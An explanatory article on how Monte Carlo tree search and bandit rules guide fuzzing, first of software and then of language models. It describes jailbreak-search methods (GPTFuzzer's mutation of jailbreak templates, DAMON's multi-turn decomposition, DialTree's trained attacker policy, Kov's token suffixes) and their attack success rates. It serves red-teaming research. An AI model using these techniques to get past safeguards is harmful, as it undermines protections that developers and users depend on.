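# How tree search guides the fuzzing of language models

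## Fuzzing a language model and keeping the results in a tree

Fuzzing tests a system by automatically generating many varied inputs and watching for failures. Miller and co-workers proposed it in 1990 for ordinary software, where a failure is typically a crash or some other bug. Manès, Han and colleagues describe it in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* as running a program repeatedly on generated inputs that may be malformed. Since 2023, researchers have also fuzzed large language models, which continue a text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. The inputs are then prompts, and a failure is a completion (one sampled response) of a kind the developer meant to prevent. This is a form of red teaming, the practice of looking for inputs that make a model behave badly, in order to measure or fix the weakness.

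People can write such inputs by hand, but this is slow, and the inputs can stop working when the model is updated. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows a hand-written prompt that got past the safeguards of one version of GPT-3.5 but failed on the next. A program can generate new inputs quickly, but it can produce far more than a tester can send to the model, so the tester needs a way to choose which earlier inputs to vary. Tree search stores each input in a tree, below the input it came from, and uses the results recorded along the branches to guide the next query.

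### The fuzzing loop

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents a clear example of the loop. The program, GPTFuzzer, starts with a pool of seeds, which are inputs used to make new ones. The first seeds are 77 texts that people had written to get chatbots to answer requests they would normally refuse, each with a slot for a test question. In every round, the program picks a seed and mutates it by having a second language model rewrite the text. It then puts a test question into the slot and sends the result to the target model, the model under test. A judge, in this case a small classifier trained on hand-labelled responses, decides whether the completion counts as a failure. If it does, the new text joins the pool and can be picked in later rounds. Otherwise, the program discards it. The loop ends when the program has used up its query budget, the number of calls to the target that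 the tester allows, or meets another stopping rule. In one experiment, the budget was 500 queries per test question.

This is mostly how any software fuzzer works, with two parts replaced. Conventional fuzzers mutate a file by flipping bits or bytes, which would turn a sentence into gibberish, so a model rewrites the text instead. The judge replaces the crash as the sign that a test has found a problem. A crash needs no interpretation, but a person or a model has to read a completion to know whether it is harmful.

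GPTFuzzer can use tree search in its first step, picking the seed. It can also pick seeds at random, in rotation, or by a rule that scores each seed on its past results. Choosing a seed is hard because a single round provides little information.

### What one trial reveals

Software fuzzers use code coverage, a record of which parts of the program an input causes to run, to guide their search. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (Luo, Herrera and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy program that takes two numbers and hides a bug behind three nested conditions: the first number must exceed 10, then it must exceed 20, and then the second number must exceed 10. The input (15, 0) does not trigger the bug, but it reaches a line that no earlier input reached, so a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps it. A mutation to (25, 0) satisfies the second condition, and (25, 25) triggers the bug. Because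 the fuzzer keeps inputs that make partial progress, it can work towards a failure in small steps without having seen one.

Language models have no good equivalent of code coverage. A model carries out much the same arithmetic whatever text it receives, so a list of executed instructions barely distinguishes an input that leads to a refusal from one that leads to a harmful answer. Researchers have devised substitutes for neural networks, the best known of which is neuron coverage. It counts how many of the network's units a set of inputs activates, much as code coverage counts the statements a program executes. In *DeepSmartFuzzer*, Demir, Eniser and Sen (2019) based a fuzzer for image classifiers on measures of this kind, but acknowledged that other researchers had pointed out the measures' limitations. Such measures also require access to the inside of the network, and a tester using a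 commercial model's public interface doesn't have it. Yu and colleagues therefore judge only the response instead of measuring coverage. If the judge answers only yes or no, an input that nearly succeeded scores zero, just like one that had no chance of succeeding.

The model's response also depends partly on chance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software normally samples from those probabilities, so the same input can produce a refusal once and a harmful completion the next time. If an input produces a failure in one completion out of ten, ten queries will all miss the weakness about 35 percent of the time. Comparisons between inputs are even less reliable. If one input causes a failure 30 percent of the time and another does so 10 percent of the time, and each is tried once, the first comes out ahead in only 27 percent of comparisons. The second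 comes out ahead in 7 percent, and the two tie in the remaining 66 percent.

One remedy for this randomness is to turn off sampling in the target model, as Yu and colleagues did when they measured how well their 77 initial seeds worked. Deterministic output makes the measurement repeatable, but users of a deployed model generally see sampled completions, and a failure that occurs in one completion out of ten may never appear in the deterministic one. The search as a whole also remains random, because the rewriting model still samples so that running it several times on one seed produces different mutants. The search needs to estimate how often a seed's mutants succeed, and a single mutant gives little evidence of that. A better estimate requires averaging over repeated trials, and each trial used to improve one seed's average leaves one fewer for the others.

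### Seeds as slot machines

Mathematicians call this kind of dilemma the multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A player faces several machines, each with its own fixed probability of paying out, and can learn about these probabilities only by spending coins.

Of three slot machines, the first has paid three times in ten plays, the second has paid nothing in two, and the third is untried. A player who always chooses the machine with the best record so far will stay at the first indefinitely and never discover that the third pays half the time. Staying with what has worked is called exploitation, and trying what is still uncertain is called exploration. A player who only explores, dividing coins equally among the machines, will keep wasting most of them on the two worse machines long after the records show which is best. Sensible strategies mix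 exploitation and exploration. They favour machines with good records but keep returning to those with short ones, because two plays without a payout are weak evidence that a machine is bad.

In fuzzing, each seed is a slot machine. Playing it means mutating the seed once, querying the target model and reading the judge's verdict, and a payout is a failure of the target. Fuzzing a language model allows far fewer plays than fuzzing software. The software fuzzers that Luo and colleagues measured averaged between roughly 60 and 210 inputs a second, fast enough to get through GPTFuzzer's 500 queries in less than ten seconds. In the same measurements, one fuzzer with a learned selection rule had more than twice the overhead of a simple rule of thumb and found nothing extra. That overhead matters much less for language models, because querying a large model takes far longer than choosing a seed,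 but a more sophisticated rule may still not choose better seeds.

A casino has a fixed set of unrelated slot machines, but in fuzzing every success adds a new seed that is an altered copy of an old one. A plain bandit rule ignores these relationships and treats the pool as a flat list. Yu and colleagues warn that a seed that happens to succeed early can then be selected more and more often, until its descendants fill the pool and other promising seeds are rarely tried. To address this, they record in a tree which seed each new one came from.

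### The four stages of the search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) became established as a method for playing games. The root of its tree is the current position, and the children of any position are the positions one move later. The full tree of a serious game is far too large to examine, so the algorithm builds only part of it. According to the survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), it works in iterations until it reaches a set number of them or a time limit. The resulting tree is lopsided because the search puts more effort into the parts that look promising so far, as *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) describes.

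Each iteration has four stages. The first, selection, starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the best score until it reaches a node without children. The usual scoring rule, UCT, adds a node's average result to a bonus that is larger for nodes with fewer visits, so each choice among siblings is a small bandit problem. In GPTFuzzer, the root only connects the initial seeds, which are its children. The mutants that the program has kept are descendants of those seeds.

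The next step is expansion. A game-playing algorithm adds a node for a position not yet in the tree, while a fuzzer mutates the seed it just selected.

The third stage, simulation, changes the most. In a game, nobody knows the value of a position midway through, so the algorithm plays random moves from there to the end and uses the result as a rough estimate. A fuzzer instead sends the new input to the target model, and the judge's verdict on the completion becomes the reward, the number the search receives for the trial. Each simulation is therefore a real query and uses up part of the query budget. A good outcome is also more valuable than in a game, where a won simulation is only evidence in favour of a move. In fuzzing, a good outcome is a failure the tester was looking for, and it remains a finding even if the search never visits that part of the tree again.

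Finally, the search passes the reward back up the path to the root, updating the visit count and average reward of every node on the way. This step is called backpropagation, like the training procedure for neural networks, but the search uses no gradients and does not change the target model.

Suppose the tree has three initial seeds, A, B and C, and A has two mutants, A1 and A2. The search starts at the root and selects A, then A1. The program mutates A1, the target refuses, and the reward is zero. In the version of the algorithm that Yu and colleagues published in 2024, the failed mutant never enters the tree, whereas the textbook algorithm adds the new node before the simulation. A1, A and the root still each gain a visit and no reward, so A's average will be a little lower the next time the search chooses between A, B and C, unless it was already zero.

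Counting the failure of a text two generations removed against A makes sense only if relatives of a successful input succeed more often than unrelated inputs do. The whole tree depends on this assumption. Yu and colleagues rely on it when they argue that favouring effective seeds lets new ones "inherit the valuable quality of their parents". *Evolutionary Mutation-based Fuzzing as Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a mechanical reason to believe something similar about conventional software: a mutation usually alters only a small part of the input, so the program tends to follow a path next to the one it followed before.

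The case is weaker for language models. A rewritten prompt keeps much of its parent's content, so whatever worked in the parent plausibly often survives, but a rewrite could also drop the phrase that made the parent succeed. Yu and colleagues found that some seeds were markedly more effective than others against the same target, but this does not show that mutants inherit those differences. A direct test would use equal numbers of queries on the mutants of successful and unsuccessful seeds and compare the success rates. If the rates were the same, the averages in the tree would not help predict the result of the next query, and picking seeds at random would work just as well.

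### Earlier uses in software and image recognition

Researchers began treating fuzzing as a bandit problem about ten years before they fuzzed language models. Luo and colleagues credit Woo and co-workers with one of the first formulations, in 2013, which rewarded the fuzzer for finding unique bugs. Luo and colleagues consider this reward impractical because such bugs are so rare. Later systems used coverage instead. In *EcoFuzz*, Yue, Wang and colleagues found that the popular fuzzer AFL spent too much effort on seeds whose paths the program already ran often, and they recast the division of effort among seeds as a variant of the bandit problem. By 2021, Zhao and colleagues were running MCTS over a tree of mutated seeds in a fuzzer called AlphaFuzz. MCTS had already been used to test image classifiers in 2017 and 2019, and GPTFuzzer applied it to language models in 2023.

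A tester who uses tree search on an image classifier can measure partial progress. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, treated the search for a misclassified picture as a game between two players, one choosing a visually prominent feature and the other choosing pixels within it and how to change them. Each node stored its accumulated reward and its number of visits. Simulation was still a true playout, in which random changes continued until the classifier gave the wanted wrong label or the picture had strayed too far from the original. Smaller changes earned larger rewards. On a network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights, changing an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 input values altered the label, and the search took about 0.3 seconds per image. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the tree search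 needed 14.1 changes on average, while the strongest attack of the time, which had access to the network's internals, needed 8.5.

Demir and colleagues kept the two-player game but changed the moves and the reward. Their search picked a region of the image and then a transformation, such as blur or a change of brightness, and the reward was the resulting increase in coverage. It reached higher coverage than earlier fuzzers that mutated images at random, but how closely coverage tracks actual errors was in dispute. GPTFuzzer had no pixel distance or coverage measure and relied only on the judged completion. Each node below its root holds a complete text that the tester can reuse with any number of questions, whereas the nodes in Wicker and colleagues' tree held partly altered versions of a single picture.

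## What a node stands for: a prompt, a dialogue turn or a token

A node's mean reward averages the results of every trial in the branch below it, so the choice of what a node stands for determines which trials the search treats as alike. In a tree of rewritten prompts, a branch contains prompts derived from the same earlier prompt. In a tree of dialogues, it contains conversations that begin the same way, and in a tree of token sequences, it contains strings derived from the same earlier string. The averages can lead the search to productive regions (parts of the tree whose nodes yield failures more often than the rest) only if the members of a branch cause failures at similar rates.

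### Families of mutated inputs

*Alphuzz* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest description of a tree of mutated inputs. It presents a software fuzzer that was called AlphaFuzz before publication. Each node is a seed, and each edge links a seed to one mutated from it. An artificial root sits above the initial seeds. A new input joins the tree only if it makes the program take a path that no earlier input took. When a mutation splices two seeds together, only the seed that the search selected counts as the parent, because the fuzzer picked the other one at random.

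Zhao and colleagues illustrate the mutation tree with a small program that reads a string. The program calls one function if the first character is x and another if it is y. The fuzzer starts with the inputs "x" and "y". Mutating "x" produces "xaf" and "xc", which both still enter the first function but take different branches inside it, and mutating "y" produces "ym". The tree now has two groups of inputs, one for each function. They therefore treat the mutation tree as an approximation of the execution tree, the tree of all the paths the program can take. The approximation takes little computation because a fuzzer already keeps track of which seed it mutated.

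A fuzzer that scores each seed separately would score both "xaf" and "xc" highly, because each reached new code. It would keep mutating them as long as the first function kept yielding new branches, and could neglect the second function for a long time. A tree search first compares the whole "x" family with the whole "y" family.

Standard MCTS doesn't quite fit such a tree, because it always descends to a node without children. That works in a game, where an inner node is only a position on the way to later ones, but in fuzzing an inner node is also an input that the fuzzer can mutate again. Under the standard rule, once "x" had children, the fuzzer could never choose it again, however many useful mutants it might still produce. AlphaFuzz therefore gives every inner node an extra leaf, called a variant, which represents the seed itself. The inner node keeps the statistics for the whole family,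 and the variant keeps those for the seed alone. When the search reaches the "x" family, it chooses between "xaf", "xc" and the variant of "x", and choosing the variant means mutating "x" again. GPTFuzzer instead stops at an inner node with a certain probability.

The reward in AlphaFuzz is the number of program branches that a child covers and its siblings do not. For an inner node, the fuzzer first pools the branches covered by the seed and all its descendants. In the example, "xaf" covers two branches that neither "xc" nor "x" covers, so its reward is two. The branch that leads into the function adds nothing to any of the three rewards, because all three inputs cover it. The search divides the reward by the number of times it has selected the node. A node's value can therefore fall when repeated mutations find nothing new, but also when a sibling reaches the same code, whereas a slot machine's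 past payouts don't shrink when another machine pays.

Each round consists of a batch of mutations and program runs. After the round, the fuzzer adds any newly covered branches to the records of the selected node and all its ancestors, and raises their selection counts by one. A fuzzer for language models that sends one query per round gets far less information from each visit to a node.

### How well AlphaFuzz worked

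Zhao and colleagues compared AlphaFuzz with AFL, the fuzzer it extends, and with three other modified versions of AFL that choose seeds differently. They ran every fuzzer on every program for 24 hours and repeated this ten times. The programs included 188 binaries with planted memory bugs from the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The rest were 18 programs from the UniFuzz benchmark and 12 other real-world programs.

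| Fuzzer | Bugs found, CGC | Bugs found, UniFuzz | Vulnerabilities found, 12 other programs | UniFuzz programs on which AlphaFuzz covered significantly more code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFuzz | 87 | 53 | 11 | – |
| AFL | 83 | 35 | 4 | 7 of 18 |
| AFLFast | 83 | 41 | 6 | 9 of 18 |
| EcoFuzz | 73 | 25 | 5 | 8 of 18 |
| FairFuzz | 76 | 30 | 5 | 10 of 18 |

AlphaFuzz found the most bugs in all three sets, but its lead over AFL on the CGC programs was small. AlphaFuzz found 70 bugs there in every one of the ten runs, and AFL found 69, so most of AlphaFuzz's advantage came from bugs found in only some runs. On UniFuzz, seven of the 18 extra bugs came from one program, pdftotext. AFLFast covered significantly more code in that program but found one bug to AlphaFuzz's eight, so higher coverage, which the search was maximising, did not always lead to more bugs. AlphaFuzz's average coverage was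 higher than AFL's on 15 of the 18 UniFuzz programs, but the difference was statistically significant on only seven.

These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the tree. AlphaFuzz differs from AFL in its reward and its selection rule as well as in grouping seeds by ancestry. EcoFuzz is the closest to a control because it treats seeds as a multi-armed bandit with no tree, but it uses a different reward. Isolating the tree's effect would require removing only the tree from AlphaFuzz and keeping its reward. Zhao and colleagues varied the weight of the bonus for rarely visited nodes. With no bonus, average coverage was 8.38 percent on UniFuzz, against 8.46 percent at the best setting, and 2.59 percent on the CGC programs, against 2.75 percent. The bonus seems to have made little difference to coverage, at least on UniFuzz, so any advantage AlphaFuzz had more likely came from the tree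 or the reward.

### Grouping seeds by what they do

A tree can also group seeds by how the program behaves when it runs them, rather than by ancestry. *Reinforcement Learning-based Hierarchical Seed Scheduling for Greybox Fuzzing* (Wang, Song and Yin, 2021) describes AFL-HIER, a fuzzer that groups seeds this way and puts them all at the leaves of its tree. The top level groups seeds that execute the same functions. The second level splits each group by the jumps the seeds take between blocks of code, and the third splits those groups by how close the values that the program compares came to matching. The search picks a group, then a smaller group inside it, and finally a seed.

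Wang and colleagues designed this grouping to deal with an excess of seeds. Suppose a bug appears only when a 32-bit number in the input has a particular value. A fuzzer that keeps partial progress stores inputs that match one byte, then two, then three, and has to choose among many partial matches. A finer measure of coverage detects more progress but also fills the pool with seeds that differ only slightly. Grouping these seeds prevents near-duplicates from taking up most of the search.

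AFL-HIER's tree groups seeds by behaviour, so two seeds with different ancestors can share a group, and a mutant that behaves unlike its parent goes into a different one. Members of a group therefore behave similarly, whereas members of a family in AlphaFuzz are only likely to. Grouping by behaviour requires extra measurement, which slows the fuzzer down. Zhao and colleagues also object that a group's average combines new seeds with old ones that the fuzzer has already mutated many times, so a promising new seed can get a poor score.

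On the CGC programs, AFL-HIER found 77 bugs and AFLFast found 61. These counts can't be compared with AlphaFuzz's, because AFLFast found 83 bugs in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of tree directly by building both on AFL++, a successor to AFL. The mutation tree found 88 CGC bugs and 59 UniFuzz bugs, while the behaviour tree found 85 and 55. The mutation tree also covered significantly more code on nine of the 18 UniFuzz programs and significantly less on two. It did slightly better overall, and recording ancestry adds almost no overhead.

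A tester of language models could also group prompts by the responses they produce. That would require a measure of how similar two responses are, to replace function and branch coverage. GPTFuzzer instead groups prompts by ancestry, which it can record without analyzing the responses.

### Conversations as paths

Some failures appear only after several exchanges with a model. To search for these, the tester can build a tree in which each path from the root is a conversation. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the next move, and the reward measures how the conversation turned out. Because the state includes the target's replies, the tree is specific to one target and usually to one test request.

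*DAMON* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses MCTS on such a tree. It turns a test request into a series of smaller messages. The state consists of the exchanges in which the target has answered and the remaining messages, starting with the first one it refused. Each node also stores a score and a visit count. An action applies one of three preset strategies to rework the first refused message into new ones. DAMON then sends the remaining messages to the target, and GPT-4o rates the harmfulness of the result from 1 to 5. This rating is the reward, and only a 5 counts as a success. DAMON then adds the newly answered messages, up to the next refusal, to the accepted part of the dialogue.

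An edge in this tree is therefore a change of strategy, and it can add several exchanges or none. Yin's web page about *DAMON* describes each turn of the conversation as a move in a game, which is simpler than what the algorithm does. The averages in the tree indicate which strategies are worth pursuing from a given point in a conversation, but they don't directly measure individual messages, because a single rating covers the whole dialogue.

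DAMON also stops expanding any node at which the target has refused nothing, even if the conversation did not succeed, because Zhang and colleagues consider further work on such a node redundant. This saves queries, but DAMON therefore abandons a branch if the target answers every message harmlessly or evasively. It could also abandon a branch if it misclassified an unusually worded refusal as an answer.

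Zhang and colleagues tested five target models, all from before 2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. On HarmBench, a standard collection of test requests, DAMON's attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the judge counts a failure) ranged from 83 to 92 percent. The rate for ActorAttack, an earlier method that follows predefined dialogue patterns, ranged from 78.5 to 85 percent. On GPT-4o, the strongest target, ActorAttack scored half a point higher than DAMON. GPT-4o both supplied the reward during DAMON's search and judged the final results, so some of DAMON's successes may reflect the search adapting to this judge.

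### Using the tree to train a policy

DialTree also builds a tree of conversations, but uses it to train a policy, here a language model that writes the tester's next message. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues describe it in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025, revised March 2026). The state is the test goal and the whole conversation so far, including the policy's private reasoning. An action is a new piece of reasoning and a new message, so each edge is one turn. The target receives the messages and its own replies, but not the goal or the reasoning. The reward is 1 if a safety classifier scores any of the target's responses above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

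In the main experiments, the policy wrote four candidate messages at every node, and conversations lasted up to five turns. Without pruning, five turns would produce 4⁵, or 1,024, conversations for each goal. DialTree discards messages in the wrong format and conversations that have drifted off topic. If too many remain, it keeps a random selection. Because DialTree does not choose branches by how likely they are to succeed, it does not need visit counts or the UCT rule. Once the tree is complete, training compares the rewards of conversations with the same goal and makes the policy more likely to write messages like those in the successful ones.

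DAMON stores what it learns in scores that apply to the particular request and target for which it built the tree. DialTree instead stores it in the weights of a policy, which the tester can then use on new goals and targets. Guo and colleagues tested this policy without the tree. After training against a model with only one billion parameters, the policy reached an average success rate of 81.5 percent on 12 other models, including several released in 2025. This was 44.2 percentage points above the best earlier method. GPT-4o judged the final results but had no part in the training reward.

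The tree accounts for only part of that margin, which measures the whole training method. In a smaller experiment on three targets, Guo and colleagues replaced the tree with independent conversations but kept the format and topic checks, and the average success rate fell by 9.8 points. Keeping the tree but removing both checks lowered it by about 25 points. The tree thus helped the policy learn, but only when the checks kept it from filling up with useless conversations.

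Making the tree larger did not always help either. Success rates rose as the maximum length of training conversations went from one turn to five, then dropped slightly at seven. Guo and colleagues suspect that a single reward for the whole conversation becomes too sparse a signal when the conversation is long. The wording of the sampled conversations overlapped less as the number of branches per node increased from one to four, but the overlap rose again at eight because the policy had begun to produce similar messages.

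### Token sequences as states

The terms state, action and reward come from a mathematical framework called the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The next state can depend only on the current state and the chosen action. If earlier events matter, the state has to include them, which is why a dialogue state contains the whole conversation.

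Moss (2024), in *Kov*, applied this framework to token sequences. The state is the sequence of tokens in a prompt and the target's response. An action replaces the end of the prompt with a new sequence of eight tokens, and the next state is the changed prompt with the new response. The reward is the average of the scores that an OpenAI moderation system gives the response in eleven categories of harm. In preliminary tests on five requests, the method worked on GPT-3.5 and failed on GPT-4.

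Each state in Kov is a token sequence, but an edge changes the prompt's ending rather than adding a token, so the prompt stays the same length. The algorithm develops each new ending from an earlier one. The tree is therefore more like a tree of mutated inputs than one that builds a text token by token. Researchers have built token-by-token trees over the target's own output, where each path is a possible reply.

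The framework fits fuzzing imperfectly because a tester needs a different result from the search. Solving a Markov decision process means finding a way of acting that earns a high total reward, so a game-playing program uses its tree to choose the best next move. A tester wants the failing input itself, wherever it is in the tree, so Kov returns the state with the highest score instead of the best action at the root.

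### When a node can have any number of children

A Go player has at most 361 points on which to place a stone, but there is no limit to the versions of a prompt a rewriting model can produce or the ways a tester can continue a conversation. Even Kov's eight-token endings would number more than 10³⁶ with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. This is a problem for MCTS because the usual selection rule tries every child once before returning to any of them. If there is always another untried child, the search keeps adding nodes directly below the root and never goes deeper. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017) reports that plain MCTS also produces very shallow trees in planning problems with very many possible actions or states.

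The simplest remedy is to give each node a fixed number of children. DAMON allows three, one for each strategy, and DialTree generated four in its main experiments. This guarantees that the search goes deeper, but if none of the first few children is any good, that part of the tree has no way to improve. AlphaFuzz and GPTFuzzer set no fixed number and add a mutant only if it reaches new code or causes a failure.

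Another remedy is progressive widening, which lets the number of children grow with the number of visits. *A0C* (2018) traces the idea to work by Coulom in 2007, in which the number grew with the logarithm of the visits. The form now in common use, as in *Action-Gradient Monte Carlo Tree Search for Non-Parametric Continuous (PO)MDPs* (2025), is

number of children ≤ k · N^α

where N is the node's visit count, k is a positive constant and α lies between 0 and 1. When the node has fewer children than the limit, the search may add one. Otherwise it has to choose among those it already has. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013) describes the result as a tree that first grows deeper and then slowly wider. Kov uses progressive widening to limit how many new endings it tries at each node.

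The exponent α controls how fast the tree widens. At α = 0, the limit on the number of children is fixed at k. At α = 1 and k = 1, every visit could add a new child, and the search would never have to return to an old one. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, the limit is the square root of the visit count: two children after four visits, ten after 100, and 22 after 500. GPTFuzzer's budget is 500 queries per question. If the search divided these evenly under this rule, each of the 22 children would receive about 23 visits, enough to estimate a failure rate of 10 percent with a standard error of about six percentage points. One level further down, each of those children would have four children with five or six visits each, and their averages would be almost worthless.

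*Provably Efficient Long-Horizon Exploration in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) similarly criticizes common widening schedules for branching so quickly that the tree ends up with many short branches near the starting point. It also points out that progressive widening ignores observed rewards when deciding whether to add a child, so a node whose children have all failed gets new ones at the same rate per visit as a node whose children keep succeeding. AlphaFuzz's variants do better here because mutating a seed again competes directly with exploring its existing children, and the scores of both depend on the coverage they have achieved.

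New children may also be nearly identical to old ones. *Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Domains* (2020) notes that this happens regularly with continuous actions, and that ordinary MCTS wastes effort by keeping separate statistics for each. The paper proposes counting each result towards similar actions too, weighted by their similarity. Similarity is much harder to calculate for prompts than for steering angles, because a small change in wording can decide whether the target refuses.

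The target's sampled replies also add branches to a dialogue tree, since each reply to the same message leads to a different conversation. DAMON and DialTree sample one reply and continue from it, and Kov stores the first response to each action and reuses it. A message that met with an unlucky refusal may therefore look worse than it is for the rest of the search. Double progressive widening applies the same limit to outcomes as to actions. The search collects new replies to a message until it reaches the limit, then picks among the stored ones in proportion to how often each has occurred. Every new reply requires another query, so a tester with a small query budget must choose between trying more messages and learning more about those already in the tree.

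## Choosing the next node from mean rewards and visit counts

UCT ranks nodes by their mean reward plus a bonus for having few visits. The size of this bonus comes from a standard result about averages.

### From an average to an upper bound

Suppose a fuzzer has tried a seed s times, and each trial gave a reward between 0 and 1. The mean of these rewards is an estimate of the seed's true average, the value the mean would approach over endless trials. Hoeffding's inequality limits how wrong the estimate is likely to be. The probability that the mean falls short of the true average by ε or more is at most

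e^(−2sε²)

A tester can choose an acceptably small probability and solve for ε. The bandit algorithm UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer analysed in 2002, uses t⁻⁴, where t is the total number of trials on all seeds so far. Setting the two expressions equal gives

ε = √(2 ln t / s)

A seed's mean reward plus ε is an upper confidence bound. After 100 trials in total, the chance that a given seed's true average reward lies above its bound is at most one in 100 million. UCB1 always picks the seed with the highest bound.

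A seed can have the highest bound because its mean reward is high, in which case another trial is likely to succeed, or because it has had few trials. If a seed with few trials turns out to be bad, its bound drops within a few queries and the search moves on to other seeds. Language-model fuzzers can run so few trials that the bound is often above 1, the largest possible reward. Such a bound is useless as an estimate of the seed's success rate, but the search uses it only to rank seeds.

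### The rule in GPTFuzzer

Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*, applied UCB1 to the choice among the children of each node and named the result UCT, for "UCB applied to trees". GPTFuzzer uses a slightly modified version. At each node, it moves to the child with the highest value of

score = mean reward + c · √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here N is the parent's visit count, n is the child's, and the square root is the bonus. A child's bonus shrinks as the search visits it, because n is in the denominator, and quadrupling n + 1 halves the bonus. Visits to the child's siblings raise N, which is in the numerator, so they increase the child's bonus. This growth is slow, a factor of about 1.6 as N goes from 10 to 500, but it never stops, so the search eventually returns to every child. Adding 1 to n gives an unvisited child a finite score. Without the 1, the formula would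 divide by zero, which programs usually avoid by trying every child once first.

The constant c sets the weight of the bonus relative to the mean. At c = 1, the score is almost the same as in UCB1. A smaller c makes the search rely more on the observed means. At c = 0.5, the reasoning above shows only that the chance of underestimating a child is at most about 1/N, or one in ten after ten visits.

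Suppose the root has ten visits and three children:

| Child | Mean reward | Visits | Score at c = 0.5 | Score at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6 | 0.91 | 1.31 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 | 0.74 | 1.27 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.52 |

At c = 0.5, the search picks A, which has the highest mean reward. At c = 1, it picks C, which has been tried only once and produced no reward. The choice switches at about c = 0.71.

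Suppose c = 0.5 and the next trial of A earns no reward. A's mean drops to 0.43 and its score to 0.82, which is still the highest. After a second trial of A without a reward, the scores are 0.75 for A, 0.76 for B and 0.79 for C, so C gets the next visit, although A still has the highest mean by a wide margin. If C also earns no reward, its score drops to 0.65, and B is next.

Yu and colleagues also tested a version without a tree, which applies the same formula to the whole pool of seeds and sets N to the total number of rounds. Their concern that an early success could dominate the pool applies to this version. The tree limits the problem because all the descendants of an initial seed sit under one child of the root.

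### Reusing seeds that already have children

If GPTFuzzer followed the standard MCTS rule of always descending to a leaf, it would stop mutating a seed after the seed's first success. It would mutate the new child until that succeeded too, then move on to the grandchild. Each seed would have at most one child, so the tree below the root would consist of separate chains, and the search would have no siblings to choose between once it entered a chain.

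GPTFuzzer avoids this with a stopping probability, p. After each move down the tree, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is less than p, the program stops and mutates the node it has reached, even if that node has children. This lets a successful seed produce more children, so the tree branches below the first level.

The value of p also affects how deep the search goes. To reach a leaf below four other seeds, the search has to pass all four without stopping, which happens 66 percent of the time at p = 0.1 but only 6 percent of the time at p = 0.5. The chance of stopping at a seed doesn't depend on how often its direct mutants succeed. In AlphaFuzz, by contrast, how often a variant is visited depends on its scores.

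A newly kept mutant enters the tree with no visits and a mean of zero, because the success that led to it being kept counts only towards its parent and the parent's ancestors. Its score is therefore just the bonus, which is largest when n = 0. Suppose A has seven visits. Its older child A1 has a mean of 0.5 from four visits, and A2 has just joined the tree. At c = 0.5, A2 scores 0.99 and A1 scores 0.94, so the next search that continues below A selects A2. If that trial fails, A2 drops to 0.72, A1 rises to 0.96, and the search returns to A1.

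A new mutant thus gets an early trial, but only when the search reaches its parent and does not stop there. Without a tree, the mutant competes with the entire pool at once. After 500 rounds at c = 0.5, its bonus would be 1.76, more than the score of a seed that had succeeded in all five of its trials. A series of successes would then keep sending the search to the newest seeds. The bonus also cannot distinguish a new idea from a paraphrase of an old one, because each node has its own visit count.

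### How large the bonus should be

The theory behind UCB1 suggests c = 1 for rewards between 0 and 1, but the best value in practice depends on the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested five values in AlphaFuzz. Their bonus is k · √(ln N / n), without the factor of 2, so k = 1.4 corresponds to c = 1 in GPTFuzzer.

On the CGC programs, average coverage rose from 2.61 percent at k = 0.014 to 2.65 percent at k = 0.14, peaked at k = 1.4, and fell to 2.58 percent at k = 14, about the same as with no bonus (k = 0). On the larger UniFuzz programs, coverage peaked at k = 0.014. At k = 1.4, it was 8.23 percent, slightly below the 8.38 percent AlphaFuzz reached with no bonus. Zhao and colleagues infer that larger and more complex programs need a smaller k, so that the search goes deeper into the tree.

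The scale of the reward may also matter. In AlphaFuzz, the reward is a number of program branches, which can be far greater than 1. A node credited with 40 branches after ten selections has a mean reward of 4. If its parent has 100 selections, the bonus is 0.95 at k = 1.4 and 0.01 at k = 0.014, so the best setting on UniFuzz used the bonus for little more than breaking ties. The differences are also small enough that chance could explain some of them. None of these values of k carries over to a language-model fuzzer, whose rewards normally lie between 0 and 1.

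Game-playing programs have had similar trouble with the constant c. *To UCT, or not to UCT?* (Domshlak and Feldman, 2013) cites several studies in which performance depended heavily on it, including one in which no single value worked reasonably well throughout some of the problems. In the Go program MoGo, the best value was zero once the program had another way of estimating a move's worth. A tester who tunes c should count the queries used for tuning, because on a budget of 500 queries per question they could easily outnumber the queries saved.

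### What UCT guarantees

Theorists usually judge a bandit rule by its regret, the reward it loses by not always playing the best arm. For many kinds of payoff, any rule's regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays. UCB1 achieves this rate. It never stops trying the worse arms, but it tries them less and less often.

This result is hard to extend to trees because the average reward from an inner node drifts as the search learns which of the node's children are better. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT can handle this drift in a decision problem with a fixed number of steps, D, and a fixed number of actions at each state. If the search multiplies the bonus by D, the error in its estimate of the root's value shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln n)/n, where n is now the number of iterations. The probability that the search recommends the wrong action at the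 root goes to zero.

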